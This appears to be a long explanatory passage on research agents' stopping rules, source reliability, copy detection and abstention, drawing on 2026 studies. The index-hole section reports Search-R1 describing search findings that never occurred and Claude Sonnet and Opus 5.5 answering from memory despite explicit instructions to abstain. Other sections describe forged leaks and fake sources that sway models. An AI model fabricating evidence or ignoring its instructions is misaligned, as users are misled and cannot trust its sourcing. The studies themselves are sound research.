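Żatuchin also calculated Chao2, a variant of Chao1 that counts how many answers mention each organization and ignores repeats within an answer. For Sonar, the system with search, Chao2 typically indicated that no organizations were missing. Yet for 32 of its 50 questions, at least one organization appeared in only one answer. In 12 of those cases, exactly one organization appeared in only one answer and none appeared in exactly two. The formula adds nothing in that situation, so the set looks complete when there is little evidence that it is. An agent shouldn't treat a Chao2 estimate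 equal to the number of organizations it has already found as a reason to stop searching.

The percentages also depended on how Żatuchin counted. His original program had discarded some rare names before checking whether they were organizations. When he reran the check on every candidate, the range for ten answers fell to 89–95%. Żatuchin heads a company that sells audits of this kind, so it is more telling that he finds no universal stopping rule in the data.

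### What several agents can show

A developer can run several agents and compare what they find, instead of repeating one search. *Multi-Agent Screening* (Chang and Zhang, 2026) shows what such a comparison can establish when agents select items from a fixed collection and a human expert judges only the selected ones.

Agreement between agents is very weak evidence that they are right, because agents built on similar models tend to make the same mistakes. Chang and Zhang prove that if all the agents see an item through the same shared representation, their answers can look identical whether the consensus is right or wrong, so adding more such agents doesn't help.

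Expert judgments also put bounds on recall. In the paper's example, three AI reviewers select 200 of 1,000 submitted papers, and experts accept 120 of the 200. The experts don't judge the other 800. If all 800 were acceptable, the reviewers would have found 120 of 920 acceptable papers, a recall of 13%. If none were, recall would be 100%.

The overlap among the reviewers' selections lowers the upper end of the range. Of the 120 accepted papers, each reviewer selected 30 that neither of the others did, each pair selected 6 that the remaining reviewer missed, and all three selected 12. Among the papers that the third reviewer did not select, the first two each selected 30 that the other missed, and they had 6 in common. The two-list formula from the previous section then gives 30 × 30 / 6 = 150 acceptable papers that nobody selected, which puts recall at 120/270, or 44%.

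Chang and Zhang rely on the formula's tendency to underestimate the number of missing cases when lists are positively dependent. If the papers one reviewer selects are at least as likely as other papers to be selected by another reviewer, 150 is a minimum and 44% is a maximum. Recall therefore lies between 13% and 44%, and more data on the same 200 papers cannot raise the lower bound.

The maximum fails if the agents specialize. If one agent reads only the German press and another only the French, they will have few finds in common, and the formula will give a high estimate of what they missed, even if together they found everything. Chang and Zhang recommend calculating the maximum separately within each specialism.

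Estimating the number of missed papers without making assumptions about the agents requires checking the unselected papers. If experts judge a random 192 of the 800 unselected papers, they can estimate the number missed to within 50, with 95% confidence. For example, if 36 of the 192 were acceptable, they would estimate 150 missed papers, give or take 50, and recall between 38% and 55%. The required sample doesn't grow with the number of agents.

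An agent can randomly sample the search results it received but didn't open, though it can't randomly sample the whole web. Suppose its searches returned 400 pages and it opened 60. It could open a random 40 of the other 340. If none of the 40 is relevant, the 340 could still include as many as 23 relevant pages, at 95% confidence.

This kind of audit catches only some of the losses. *ScholarCatalyst* (2026), a benchmark in which agents look for papers that could inspire new research, reports that about half of the target papers appeared in none of an agent's search results, so no audit of those results could find them. Agents also discarded good papers. Of the target papers that the search tool ranked in its top 100, one type of agent kept 57% and another 48%. For papers like these, rechecking the discarded results would help more than searching again.

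### When to stop

When the user wants a list, such as all directors who left in 2025, the agent can estimate how many new facts its next search will find. It divides the number of facts that only one search found by the total number of searches, counting each fact at most once per search. If the 60 sightings in the earlier example came from 12 searches, and 12 facts were found by only one search, the next search should find about 12/12 = 1 new fact. Chang and Zhang prove a similar result for agents. In their example, 90 accepted papers had only one reviewer, so a fourth, interchangeable reviewer would add at most 90/3 = 30 papers.

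The agent should keep searching while the number of new facts it expects from the next search, multiplied by the value of each, exceeds the cost of that search. Suppose a search costs 10 cents and a new fact is worth a dollar to the user. After 12 searches, the next search is worth about a dollar, so the agent should run it. If, after 40 searches, only three facts have each turned up in exactly one search, the next search is worth about 7.5 cents and the agent should stop.

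A yes-or-no question needs a different calculation, because one document can settle it. Fletcher and Stevenson (2026), in *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening*, give the example of a patent search, where one earlier description of an invention is enough to reject the application. The next document is worth reading if the chance that it changes the answer, multiplied by the benefit of changing it, outweighs the effort of reading it.

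In the director example, the agent found no announcement on the website, which left a 41% chance that the director had gone. Suppose a wrong answer would cost the user $100. Even a perfect second search of the website would have only about a 4% chance of finding an announcement, so it's worth about $4. An independent newsletter has about a 30% chance of carrying the news, so checking it is worth about $30. The agent should buy a subscription if it costs less than that.

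Fletcher and Stevenson's own formula would value the newsletter at only about $12. It multiplies the chance of a find by the average benefit of knowing the truth, but that average already includes the chance that there is something to find. In cases like the patent search, the formula therefore counts that chance twice, and an agent following it would stop searching too soon.

Their experiments still show why a recall target can be the wrong goal. They set the cost of reading each document at a thousandth of the total stakes. When rejecting a patent required strong evidence, their simplest rule read an average of 3.4 documents and reached the right decision 89% of the time. A method that aimed for a set level of recall read 2,148 documents and was always right, but the reading cost more than eight times what the right decisions were worth. But if each document had cost a hundredth as much,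 as it might for an AI agent, the long search would have done about as well as the short one.

For medical reviews, where evidence accumulates over many studies, it generally worked better to weigh the next several documents as a batch, and this makes sense for research agents too. *Bayesian Sequential Search with Censored Observations* (2026) shows that stopping at the first search that isn't worth the effort is the best policy when the value of searching can never recover. For an agent, that value often can recover, because one article may contain a case number or the name of an acting director that makes the following queries much better. An agent should therefore try a few different queries before concluding that there is nothing more to find in a source.

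If an agent can estimate only the benefit or the cost of another search well, it should be the benefit. In *SearchHorizonBench* (2026), estimating how much each search would improve the answer raised the net score by 2.5 points over the best fixed policy. Estimating cost raised it by 0.7 points, which could have been chance, and added almost nothing when the benefit was already known.

### When to change the kind of source

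When a search yields few new facts, the agent may have found nearly everything, or only everything that this kind of source contains. The search log looks the same in both cases. The agent can tell them apart by checking whether the search found items already known to exist, or by comparing its count with a total from an outside source.

| New facts per search | Known items found | Next step |
|---|---|---|
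| Many | Few | Keep searching, with more varied queries |
| Many | Most | Keep searching while it is worth the cost, since the known items may have been easy ones |
| Few | Most | Stop |
| Few | Few | Change the kind of source |

More queries of the same kind often find little that is new. In *ScholarCatalyst*, an agent's first search returned about two-thirds of the target papers it ever saw, and later searches added few because they narrowed to a subtopic. In Żatuchin's audit, the six systems together typically mentioned 38 or 39 organizations per question, 15 of which came from only one system. Repeated queries to any one system had almost stopped producing new names, even though the other systems still mentioned organizations it had missed.

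A different kind of source can reveal sites that a search has missed, as Epoch AI's work on data centres shows. The *New York Times* reported that Amazon was building in Mississippi, and Epoch AI's staff learned that some of the sites were in Madison County. They looked through satellite images of the county and found a large area of freshly cleared land, with buildings they recognized as similar to those at an Amazon site in Indiana. More searching for press releases might never have located them. Coverage rose from 15% to 46%, but not all of that rise can be due to the images, since the staff also added many more sites and limited the database mostly to data centres that opened in 2024 or later.

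Sometimes the best new source is a person. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) weighs the effort of one more search against the chance that it will make asking a person unnecessary. If asking is easy, the agent should ask at once and keep searching while it waits. If asking is burdensome, it should ask only after several searches have failed. For the director, a call to the institute may take less effort than a tenth query, although the press office may decline to comment.

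A program outside the model should apply whatever stopping rule the developer chooses, because *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) found that agents rarely stop based on their own judgments of the evidence.

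## Where else might the missing facts be, and how far can those sources be trusted?

An event usually leaves traces with everyone it involves. If a research institute's director leaves, the institute may publish nothing, but a recruitment firm may sign a contract to find a successor, a new employer may announce the appointment, and colleagues may talk to a reporter. Once an agent has exhausted the official pages, it should ask who else had a reason to record the event, and check those records if its tools can reach them.

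### The main alternatives

| Source | What it tends to record | Who pays for it or feeds it | What it leaves out | How to check a claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade press | Appointments, deals and disputes in one industry | Advertisers and subscribers; press offices and people in the industry | Small firms, and stories that would cost it advertisers or access | Look for a document or named witness that the press release lacks |
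| Insider newsletters | Departures and internal quarrels, often before any announcement | Subscribers; current and former staff with motives of their own | Whatever the informants don't know or want to hide | Compare old issues with what later came out |
| Court records | Accusations, sworn statements, exhibits, rulings | The parties to the case | Private settlements, arbitration, sealed papers | Read the exhibits and the other side's reply |
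| Procurement records | Public bodies' tenders, suppliers and prices | The public bodies that buy | Purchases below a threshold, secret contracts | Compare with payments and the supplier's accounts |
| Freedom-of-information releases | Internal emails, memos and data | The agency that holds them | Conversations, lost files, exempt passages | Compare the release with the wording of the request |
| Filings by counterparties | The other side of a deal or grant | The supplier, investor or funder, under its own reporting duties | Deals too small to matter to that party | Match dates and amounts with the institution's accounts |
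| Web archives | Earlier versions of web pages | Libraries and donors; automatic crawlers and people who save pages | Pages behind a login, changes between two copies | Find the last copy with the text and the first without it |
| Paper archives | Minutes, letters, personnel files | The institution that hands over its papers | Destroyed files, and files still closed to readers | Ask the archivist where a file came from and what is missing beside it |

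A publication's reliance on a company for money or material matters most when the story is about that company. The trade site Crowdfund Insider, for example, invites companies to submit press releases. *The Record*, which covers computer security, belongs to the security company Recorded Future. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it took down a malicious Russian plan to spread misinformation* appears under a notice that the site may earn a commission when readers buy through its links. That commission would be a reason to double-check a recommendation of antivirus software, but not to doubt a story about Russian propaganda.

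Court files mix strong evidence with weak. In April 2025 former OpenAI employees filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Fortune (2025) reported that it included a declaration by Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, who accused the chief executive, Sam Altman, of lying to employees about how much he knew about the company's practices. Markov could know first-hand what Altman had told the staff, but would have had to infer what Altman knew. By then he was also working for Anthropic, a competitor. An agent can cite the filing as proof that Markov made the accusation, but would need a ruling, an exhibit or another witness to treat the accusation as true.

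A freedom-of-information request can produce an unpublished record, but only if the agency has it and the law doesn't exempt it. A reply of "no records found" means that the agency's search found nothing, but the search may have missed the record. An agency's counterparties sometimes publish information missing from its releases. For example, GlaxoSmithKline's trial register supplied results for four of the antidepressant trials whose results were missing from the FDA's release.

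Web archives can also show roughly when something was deleted. If a copy of the leadership page archived on 3 March has the director's name and one from 19 April doesn't, the institute removed the name between those dates. The director may have left earlier, though, or only changed jobs within the institute.

### Two reports, or one report twice

Suppose an agent gives the departure prior odds of 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. It then finds a report that the director has left, in a newsletter that would carry such a report in 40% of cases where the director had gone and 10% of cases where the director hadn't. The likelihood ratio is 4, so the odds become 1 to 1, or 50%. A second, independent report of the same quality multiplies them by 4 again:

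1/4 × 4 × 4 = 4, or 80%

If the second outlet reprints whatever the first one publishes, its report was certain to appear once the first one had, whether or not the director left. Its likelihood ratio is 1:

1/4 × 4 × 1 = 1, or 50%

In general, the agent needs the likelihood ratio of the second report *given that the first exists*, but it often can't tell whether the second outlet did its own reporting. If the outlet reprints the first story with probability c and otherwise investigates independently, the ratio is (c + (1 − c) × 0.4) / (c + (1 − c) × 0.1).

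| Chance that the second outlet simply reprints | Belief after both reports |
|---|---|
| 0% | 80% |
| 5% | 75% |
| 20% | 65% |
| 50% | 56% |
| 100% | 50% |

The belief falls quickly because reprinting takes no effort and always produces a story, while investigating often turns up nothing. A second report is therefore more likely to be a copy than the agent first estimated. Counting copies as confirmations causes a much larger error when there are many. If the agent treated an original and four reprints as five independent reports, its belief would rise from 20% to 99.6%, when it should rise only to 50%.

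*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) found that two small language models, Llama 3.2 and phi4, relied on the number of reports and ignored a note that the reports shared a source. A table showing where each report came from worked better than an instruction for Llama 3.2 and Gemini Flash, but phi4 ignored the table too. Developers who use such models should merge the copies before giving them to the model.

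### Tracing reports to a common origin

An agent can check whether two reports share an origin by following their links and attributions, such as "according to", back to the earliest version. If there are no links, it can compare dates and look for shared quotations or, better, shared mistakes, because two reporters working independently are unlikely to misspell a director's name the same way.

Different wording is weak evidence that two reports are independent. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, a detector based on text similarity never recognized a language model's rewrites as copies. Checking whether a report added new names and quotations worked better, and caught most of the rewrites by the model phi4. In tests on real articles, this check cut the share of lies that the judging model accepted from reworded copies from 67% to 14%. In simulations, the share fell to between 20% and 41%.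 But the check caught only 17% of ordinary news stories derived from the same source, and an attacker can defeat it by inventing details.

If a detector catches 90% of copies and its misses are independent, it will miss at least one of ten copies 65% of the time, and one miss is enough to make a single source look like two. Copy detection also can't catch sources that coordinate without copying each other. An agent should therefore ask what each reporter saw or whom they spoke to. Two reporters who interview the same informant provide only one witness, even if their articles are entirely different.

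### Would the institution have denied it anyway?

An official denial also has a likelihood ratio: the chance of the denial if the claim is true, divided by the chance if it is false. With invented but plausible numbers, a claim that starts at 50% changes as follows:

| The institution's habits | Chance of denial if true | Chance of denial if false | Belief in the claim after a denial |
|---|---|---|---|
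| Denies every damaging story | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| Admits some true stories | 60% | 90% | 40% |
| Would pay heavily for a false denial | 10% | 90% | 10% |

An agent can estimate these chances from the institution's past denials and from what the institution would lose by lying. The agent should also check exactly what the institution denied, a detail that proved decisive in a dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements.

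In May 2024 two leaders of OpenAI's safety work resigned, and one of them, Jan Leike, at first wrote only "I resigned". In *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, a story for the news site Vox, Piper (2024) explained why departing staff said so little. Piper had seen an exit agreement that forbade them to criticize the company for the rest of their lives, or even to acknowledge that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the terms could lose vested equity, a stake in the company they had already earned. OpenAI's public pages didn't mention this, and the people who knew had a strong financial reason not to, so their silence was no evidence that they had no complaints.

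Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee, publicly confirmed that he gave up what would probably have been a great deal of money to leave without signing and be free to speak. That sacrifice made him a better witness than an anonymous critic.

After the story appeared, a spokesperson told Piper, "We have never canceled any current or former employee's vested equity", and added that the company would not do so if people refused to sign. But Piper had reported that the agreement threatened the equity, and a company can make a threat without carrying it out. Asked whether the statement was a change of policy, the spokesperson answered only, "This statement reflects reality."

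A company with no such clause would probably have said so. Suppose a company without the clause would answer this narrowly 10% of the time, and a company with it 50% of the time. The likelihood ratio is then 5, so the "denial" would raise the probability that the clause exists from 50% to 83%.

A day after publication, Altman acknowledged the provision and said that the company was changing it. Companies seldom admit to embarrassing clauses unless they exist, so his statement left little doubt that this one did. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) then described a message, read by its reporters, in which OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed. Vox's story prompted this coverage, but Bloomberg added evidence from a company document rather than only repeating Vox's findings.

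Altman's knowledge of the provision was harder to establish. He said he hadn't been aware of it, but Vox published incorporation papers with his signature that gave the company broad powers over former employees' equity. His signature is some evidence that he knew the terms, but he could have signed without reading every clause. An agent should therefore be more confident that the provision existed than about who knew of it.

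### An insider who remembered wrongly

In the OpenAI case, the official pages were incomplete and insiders were right. The official record on a widely used set of US cryptographic standards was also incomplete, but the best-placed insider was wrong.

In 2000 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adopted a set of elliptic curves, mathematical objects that help secure much of the web. Part of each curve's definition is produced by putting a seed, an arbitrary number, through a scrambling function. The National Security Agency (NSA) supplied the seeds "with no explanation or justification", according to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026). Some people suspected the agency had tried many seeds until it found a curve with a secret weakness.

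The best available account came from Jerry Solinas, a longtime NSA employee. In the recollection that Anthropic quotes, the seeds came from scrambling the joke "Give Bob and Jerry a raise", "or something like that". The colleague who wrote the code didn't remember the details either, and a search for archives failed.

Weis (2019), in *Origin of FIPS 186-4 Elliptic Curves over Prime Field SEED Parameters*, filed a public records request through the site MuckRock, asking NIST for any documents on the choice of the curves. But the NSA had picked the seeds, so even a complete search of NIST's files might have found nothing.

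Weis wrote an article about the joke, and the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda relied on it when he announced a prize for the answer in 2023. Schneier passed the story on to a large audience as a rumour in *Bounty to Recover NIST's Elliptic Curve Seeds* (2023). Both hedged, with "allegedly" and "rumor has it". An agent that read all three accounts and dropped the hedges might conclude that three experts agreed, when all three accounts depended on the same memory.

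Solinas is said to have generated the seeds himself, so searchers had good reason to take his account seriously, but they put too much effort into it. Owen (2026), in *What the solved NIST P-256 seed mystery means*, reports that earlier attempts, including some by Anthropic employees, had searched for the joke and found nothing. These failures were weak evidence against his account, since nobody can try every possible joke. Faridi (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds*, notes that an Anthropic employee gave Claude the problem without mentioning the passphrase theory. Claude found the answer in under half an hour.

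Claude guessed that the program had used a standard random number generator of the 1990s. Some of the seeds had a zero at the start of every 32-bit block, which had a 1 in 5,810 probability of happening by chance, and one such generator produces exactly that pattern. Working backwards, Claude found that the generator had started from the computer's clock. The years 1997 and 1998 contain about 63 million seconds, few enough for a program to try them all. An agent should consider how long each theory takes to test as well as how likely it is, and a theory that can be ruled out in an afternoon may be worth testing first even if it is the less likely one.

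The answer can be checked without trusting Anthropic, which benefits from the publicity. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, wrote a new program to check it. If the generator starts from the clock time 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997, the 1,842nd string of 20 bytes is the seed of P-256, one of the most widely used curves. The generator has 2⁴⁸ internal states, so it can produce at most 2⁴⁸ of the 2¹⁶⁰ possible seeds. A seed made by scrambling a joke would match one of them with a probability of at most 1 in 2¹¹², or about 1 in 5 × 10³³, so the match is stronger evidence than any witness's recollection.

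About half of the usable seeds the program generated never became standards, and nobody knows why. Valsorda calculates that this left the NSA with barely 30 bits of freedom, or roughly a billion choices, while the best-known proposal for hiding a weakness needed 70 bits.

### Faked leaks and invented journalists

Honest witnesses can misremember, and some sources deceive deliberately. On 8 October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two influence campaigns whose operators had used ChatGPT. Antoniuk (2026) summarizes them for *The Record* in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*.

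Russian operators ran a supposed research centre in Latin America. Its local employees apparently didn't know who they were working for, and much of what it published was their original research. The operators also used ChatGPT to produce fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Some of these falsehoods spread so widely that fact-checkers examined them and officials issued denials.

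In the Iranian campaign, seven invented journalists pitched articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran. OpenAI found nearly 100 articles under their names, published or republished in about a dozen mostly small and midsize outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. If all seven had made the same claim, an agent that treated them as independent sources, each with a likelihood ratio of 4, would have raised its belief in the claim from 20% to 99.98%.

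The methods in this section would have caught only some of this. The invented journalists could add new details and quotations to every article, so a test for new information wouldn't have connected them. A better check is whether the journalist exists outside the articles, for example whether colleagues or sources have met them. That wouldn't have exposed the research centre, which employed real people who believed in their work. An agent would have had to ask who funded and controlled the centre.

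An agent that had learned from OpenAI's exit agreements to distrust official denials would wrongly reject true denials of fake leaks. Whether a leak is real or fake, the agent should look for evidence beyond the two sides' statements. Documents that several people could recognize supported Vox's account, as did a named former employee and, within a day, the chief executive. Typically, nobody can say where a forged document came from.

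NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), Johnson's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (2026), and *The Record* all relied on OpenAI's report for their coverage of these campaigns. Their stories count as one source for the claim that the operators used ChatGPT, because only OpenAI can see the accounts. OpenAI also didn't name the publications, which makes its findings harder to check. Langmoen's *How Iranian Operatives Used AI To Publish Fake Stories In US Media* looks more closely at one of the invented journalists, and that kind of work can add evidence.

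Some claims about the campaigns' success came from the operators' own reports to their superiors, who presumably wanted good news. According to NPR, OpenAI looked into the impact separately and found that stories placed in established media seemed to reach more people than those spread through fake social media accounts. An agent therefore can't rule out that a story was planted just because it appeared in a real publication.

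### Should official sources always come first?

Some developers give agents a fixed order of sources, with official ones at the top, as *DUET* does for company figures. Users then know in advance which source the agent will favor when sources conflict, and two runs of the same agent should settle a conflict the same way. A fixed order is also hard for outsiders to manipulate, since a hundred planted articles can't outrank a ministry's own page.

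But it gives the institution an easy way to influence the answer. If an agent with a strict official-first rule had been asked on 17 May 2024 whether OpenAI's exit agreements threatened employees' equity, it would have preferred the company's carefully worded statement to Vox's account of the agreement. The rule also depends on the agent's ability to recognize an official source. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) describes the Russian operators' claim that they had used a fake email address in the name of a regional education authority.

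The alternative, which fits the evidence better, is to judge each claim by who was in a position to know and what they stood to gain. A company register, for example, is the best source on who is legally a director but is of little use on why someone left. The weakness is that anyone can pretend to be in a position to know, as someone who forges a leak does.

Language models seem easy to fool in this way. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a message's claimed source changed how much weight models gave it, even when nothing confirmed that the source was real. Models were also more likely to adopt an error if they already treated that wrong answer as plausible, so a forgery works best when its false claim is close to what people already expect.

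Schuster and colleagues tested 13 models, and all of them preferred information with a named source to information without one, although the researchers had made up every source. The models also tended to favor newspapers with larger circulations and social media users with more followers, and a propagandist can invent or buy both. Asking a model which sources it prefers is an unreliable check, because in 38 of 195 comparisons, a model's stated preference significantly contradicted the one it had shown when answering questions.

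Training can help with part of the problem. Schuster and colleagues' training method cut the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% while preserving at least 72.5% of the models' original source preferences. But those preferences ranked sources by type, so the training makes a model stick to that ranking more firmly and doesn't teach it which sources were in a position to know the facts.

These experiments didn't compare the two policies directly, but the three cases suggest a way to combine them. An agent can favor official sources by default and let another source overrule them when it provides evidence that outsiders can verify, such as an authenticated document, an admission or a calculation that anyone can repeat. Vox's reporting and Claude's solution would both pass that test, while Solinas's recollection and the forged leaks would fail it. Some true stories would fail too. If a newsletter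 reports that the director has left but cites only one anonymous colleague, the agent can't verify the report, and should treat the departure as more likely without declaring the institute's page wrong.

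## What do current agents do when the answer is out of reach?

When an agent cannot reach the document that would settle a question, it should look for another one. If it finds none, it should abstain, which means declining to answer because the evidence does not support an answer. Experiments published in 2026 found that agents often answer anyway, using an irrelevant page or what the model remembers from training.

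### What puts an answer out of reach

An agent may be unable to read a source because it is behind a paywall or is a scan the tool can't parse. It may also fail to find the source at all. If an institute's director has just left, a trade publication's story about it may be only an hour old and not yet in the search engine's index, or it may be in Hungarian, in which case an English query may not find it. The agent can search again the next day or translate its query, but if the board minutes that record the resignation exist only on paper, no query will find them.

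Many publishers also disallow AI companies' bots in robots.txt, a public file that lists which bots may visit which parts of a site. OpenAI, for example, runs GPTBot to collect training text, OAI-SearchBot to index pages for ChatGPT's search, and ChatGPT-User to open pages at a user's request. Of these, only a block on OAI-SearchBot or ChatGPT-User can stop an agent from finding an article.

Some kinds of sites block retrieval more often than others. AnswerIndex's *llms.txt Adoption & AI Crawler Blocking Index (Nov 25, 2026)* covers popular websites of all kinds. *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, from IPTC, the news industry's technical standards body, covers 504 publishers. FT Strategies' *robots.txt as strategic intent* covers 70 large publishers, chosen to show a range of practices. Search Engine Journal gives figures for individual bots across almost 100 top British and American news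 sites.

| Sites | Date | Share that block OAI-SearchBot |
|---|---|---|
| 6,368 popular websites | November 2026 | 6.7% |
| 504 publishers | 2026 | 20% |
| 70 large publishers | July 2026 | 23% |
| Almost 100 top British and American news sites | January 2026 | 49% |

AnswerIndex first published 16.2% because, when 715 sites refused to show their robots.txt, it counted them as blocking every bot. Under the web standard, a bot may treat such a site as having no restrictions. But in practice, a site that turns away one bot may well turn away others, so 6.7% could be too low.

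Tobitt (2026), in *Eight in ten of world's biggest news websites now block AI training*, reported a higher figure for the top news sites, with 71% blocking at least one AI retrieval bot. Blocking rates for individual bots ranged from 17% for Perplexity-User to 66% for Anthropic's Claude-Web, so what an agent can read depends partly on which company built it.

Licensing deals widen these differences. Deck (2026), in *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots*, reports that Dow Jones, which owns the *Journal*, now disallows all but about 60 approved bots. Three of the approved bots belong to OpenAI, which has a licensing deal with Dow Jones's parent company. About 2% of 1,000 leading English-language publishers' sites also disallow bots by default, including the trade titles Publishers Weekly, Bloomberg Law and The Register. None of these figures is for the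 trade press alone.

A robots.txt file is only a request, and a block often fails to keep a story from AI systems. BuzzStream's *Do News Publishers That Block AI Crawlers Get Cited Less Often by* found that 82% of the top news sites that block OAI-SearchBot still appeared among the sources AI systems cited. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *AI news audit 2026* (2026), which studied Canadian journalism, found that models usually covered a paywalled story by finding a free version at another outlet, though they sometimes cited the paywalled address itself. Blocks may become more effective, since CNA's *AI giants promise publishers new way to block some scraping* (2026) describes a plan for a single standard instruction that AI companies would honour.

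Agents are most likely to miss facts that only one outlet has reported. If five newspapers cover a director's resignation and three block the agent, it can still read the other two. But an insider newsletter's exclusive has no free version elsewhere, and an agent often needs such exclusives when the official pages have a gap. The sites that remain open are also less reliable on average. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) found that 60% of reputable news sites with a robots.txt file disallow at least one AI bot, compared with 9% of misinformation sites.

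Blocking also weakens the evidence from silence. The earlier estimate was an 84% probability that the director had not left, given that neither the website nor an independent newsletter mentioned a departure. It assumed that if the director had left, the agent would have had a 72% chance of seeing the newsletter report it. If there is also a 49% chance that the newsletter blocks the agent, the 72% falls to 37% and the 84% to 69%.

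An agent can read a newsletter's robots.txt to check whether it is allowed access, but the file doesn't show paywalls, firewalls or private feeds. FT Strategies notes that *El País* blocks PerplexityBot even though its owner has a partnership with Perplexity. Publishers can supply articles to partners through private feeds, so Perplexity may still receive the articles despite the block. The agent's own log of which pages failed to open is better evidence of what it couldn't read.

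### The index-hole experiment

An agent may not notice that an answer is out of reach, because search tools almost always return something. If no page answers the query, the tool returns the closest irrelevant matches, with no sign that the search has failed.

In *Search Engines Never Say No*, Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) tested how agents handle "index holes", which are questions whose answer is in no document that the agent's search tool can return. They took 557 questions from two standard sets, Natural Questions and HotpotQA, and used a search tool covering 21 million Wikipedia passages. They ran each question once with the full index and once without the articles that answer it. In the second run, the tool also withheld any other passage containing the answer. They checked every passage the agents saw in that run and found no answers, so a right answer could only have come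 from memory.

With the ordinary tool, every agent gave many wrong answers to the unanswerable questions, and 65% of those answers repeated words from an irrelevant passage. The experimenters then replaced the tool's passages with a short message that the search had found no reliable results and that the index might not contain the information. The table shows how the agents responded, averaged over the two sets of questions.

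| Agent | Abstained with the ordinary tool | Abstained after the message | Right from memory after the message | Wrong after the message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14% | 94% | 1% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 31% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28% | 57% | 11% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2% | 3% | 33% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1% | 4% | 45% | 47% |
| Search-R1 | 0% | 1% | 5% | 94% |

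The message raised abstention from 23% to 97% on average for the two Qwen3 models, but only from 1% to 3% for Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5. (The remaining runs, about a quarter of Sonnet's, ended without any answer. A seventh agent, Sonnet 4.6, went through only some of the conditions.)

Haiku's 57% abstention rate is the average of 34% on Natural Questions and 80% on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several articles. Haiku answered correctly from memory more often on Natural Questions, so it may have abstained mainly when it couldn't produce an answer from memory.

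Search-R1 is a small model that its developers trained to search by rewarding exact matches with the correct answer, so abstaining never earned a reward. After the search tool returned a message that nothing was there, the model searched more and then answered anyway. In 72% of its wrong runs, its reasoning described findings that no search had returned. After four such messages in a row, it wrote, "I found out that the father of Laertes is Polonius," which is true in *Hamlet* but did not come from the search tool.

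The experimenters tried five wordings in all. These are the abstention rates for the two agents on which they compared them most closely:

| What the tool returned | Qwen3-8B | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary passages | 14% | 28% |
| Ordinary passages with a warning that they may be irrelevant | 18% | 29% |
| An empty list | 91% | 49% |
| A bare code for "no result" | 90% | 50% |
| The code with an explanation | 94% | 57% |
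| The code, the explanation, and advice to try another query or answer "unknown" | 97% | 81% |

The warning barely helped, because the models still had passages to use. A developer whose search tool can detect a failed search should therefore withhold the irrelevant results instead of labelling them. Adding the advice made a large difference to Haiku, but Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 still abstained only about 6% of the time.

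### When the model remembers the answer

After the message, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 gave the right answer from memory in 39% of runs, so their result was not simply a failure. A user who only wanted the fact would have been worse off if the models had abstained.

But they were wrong in 43% of cases, so when they answered, they were right slightly less than half the time. The true share of right answers is probably a little higher, because the automatic scoring counted some acceptable answers as wrong. A user can't tell the right answers from the wrong ones, since neither kind is backed by a source.

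Memory will also help less with gaps in official sources than it did in this experiment. The questions were about facts in Wikipedia, which the models had very likely seen many times in training. A model can't remember a resignation that happened after its training ended, and it may have seen little about a small research institute. If it does remember who the director is, that memory may be out of date, and it will make "the director is still in post" look like a known fact.

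Whether answering from memory is a mistake also depends on the instructions. The standard prompt instructed the agents to use the search tool and to write "unknown" if they could not answer. A model that remembered the answer could reasonably take this as permission to give it. Another condition added the requirement to answer "unknown" if the search results contained no supporting evidence. Answering from memory then plainly broke the rule, but Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 still abstained in only 17% of runs.

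For Opus 5.5, this stricter instruction mostly removed right answers. It was right from memory in 26% of runs, down from 41%, and wrong in 47%, down from 51%, a drop that could be chance. This is possibly because a wrong answer copied from an irrelevant passage appears to have a source, while a right answer from memory doesn't. If an abstention counts as neither good nor bad, the instruction helps only users who consider a wrong answer about four times as bad as a right answer is good. Someone who needs a source for every claim has more reason to use it, because an unsourced right answer is of little use to them.

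### Guessing at the end of a long search

*Demystifying Deep Search* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on WebDetective, a benchmark of 200 questions that each take several steps to answer. One question is who the father of the Australian footballer Kane Cornes is. The agent has to find Cornes's brother, then the brother's stepmother, then her husband. The benchmark uses a modified copy of Wikipedia that hides each name until the agent has visited the page before it in the chain.

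Unlike the index-hole experiment, WebDetective counts what a model remembers as evidence. If an agent missed a page, the researchers asked the model directly for the missing fact. This separated cases where the agent had enough evidence to work out the answer from cases where it should have abstained. Their "good refusal" score combines how often an agent abstained when it lacked evidence with how often its abstentions were justified.

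| Model | Correct answers | Good refusal score |
|---|---|---|
| o3-Pro | 56% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 51% | 9% |
| Grok-4 | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 45% | 29% |
| Tongyi-DeepResearch | 19% | 0% |
| Doubao-1.6-Flash | 14% | 54% |

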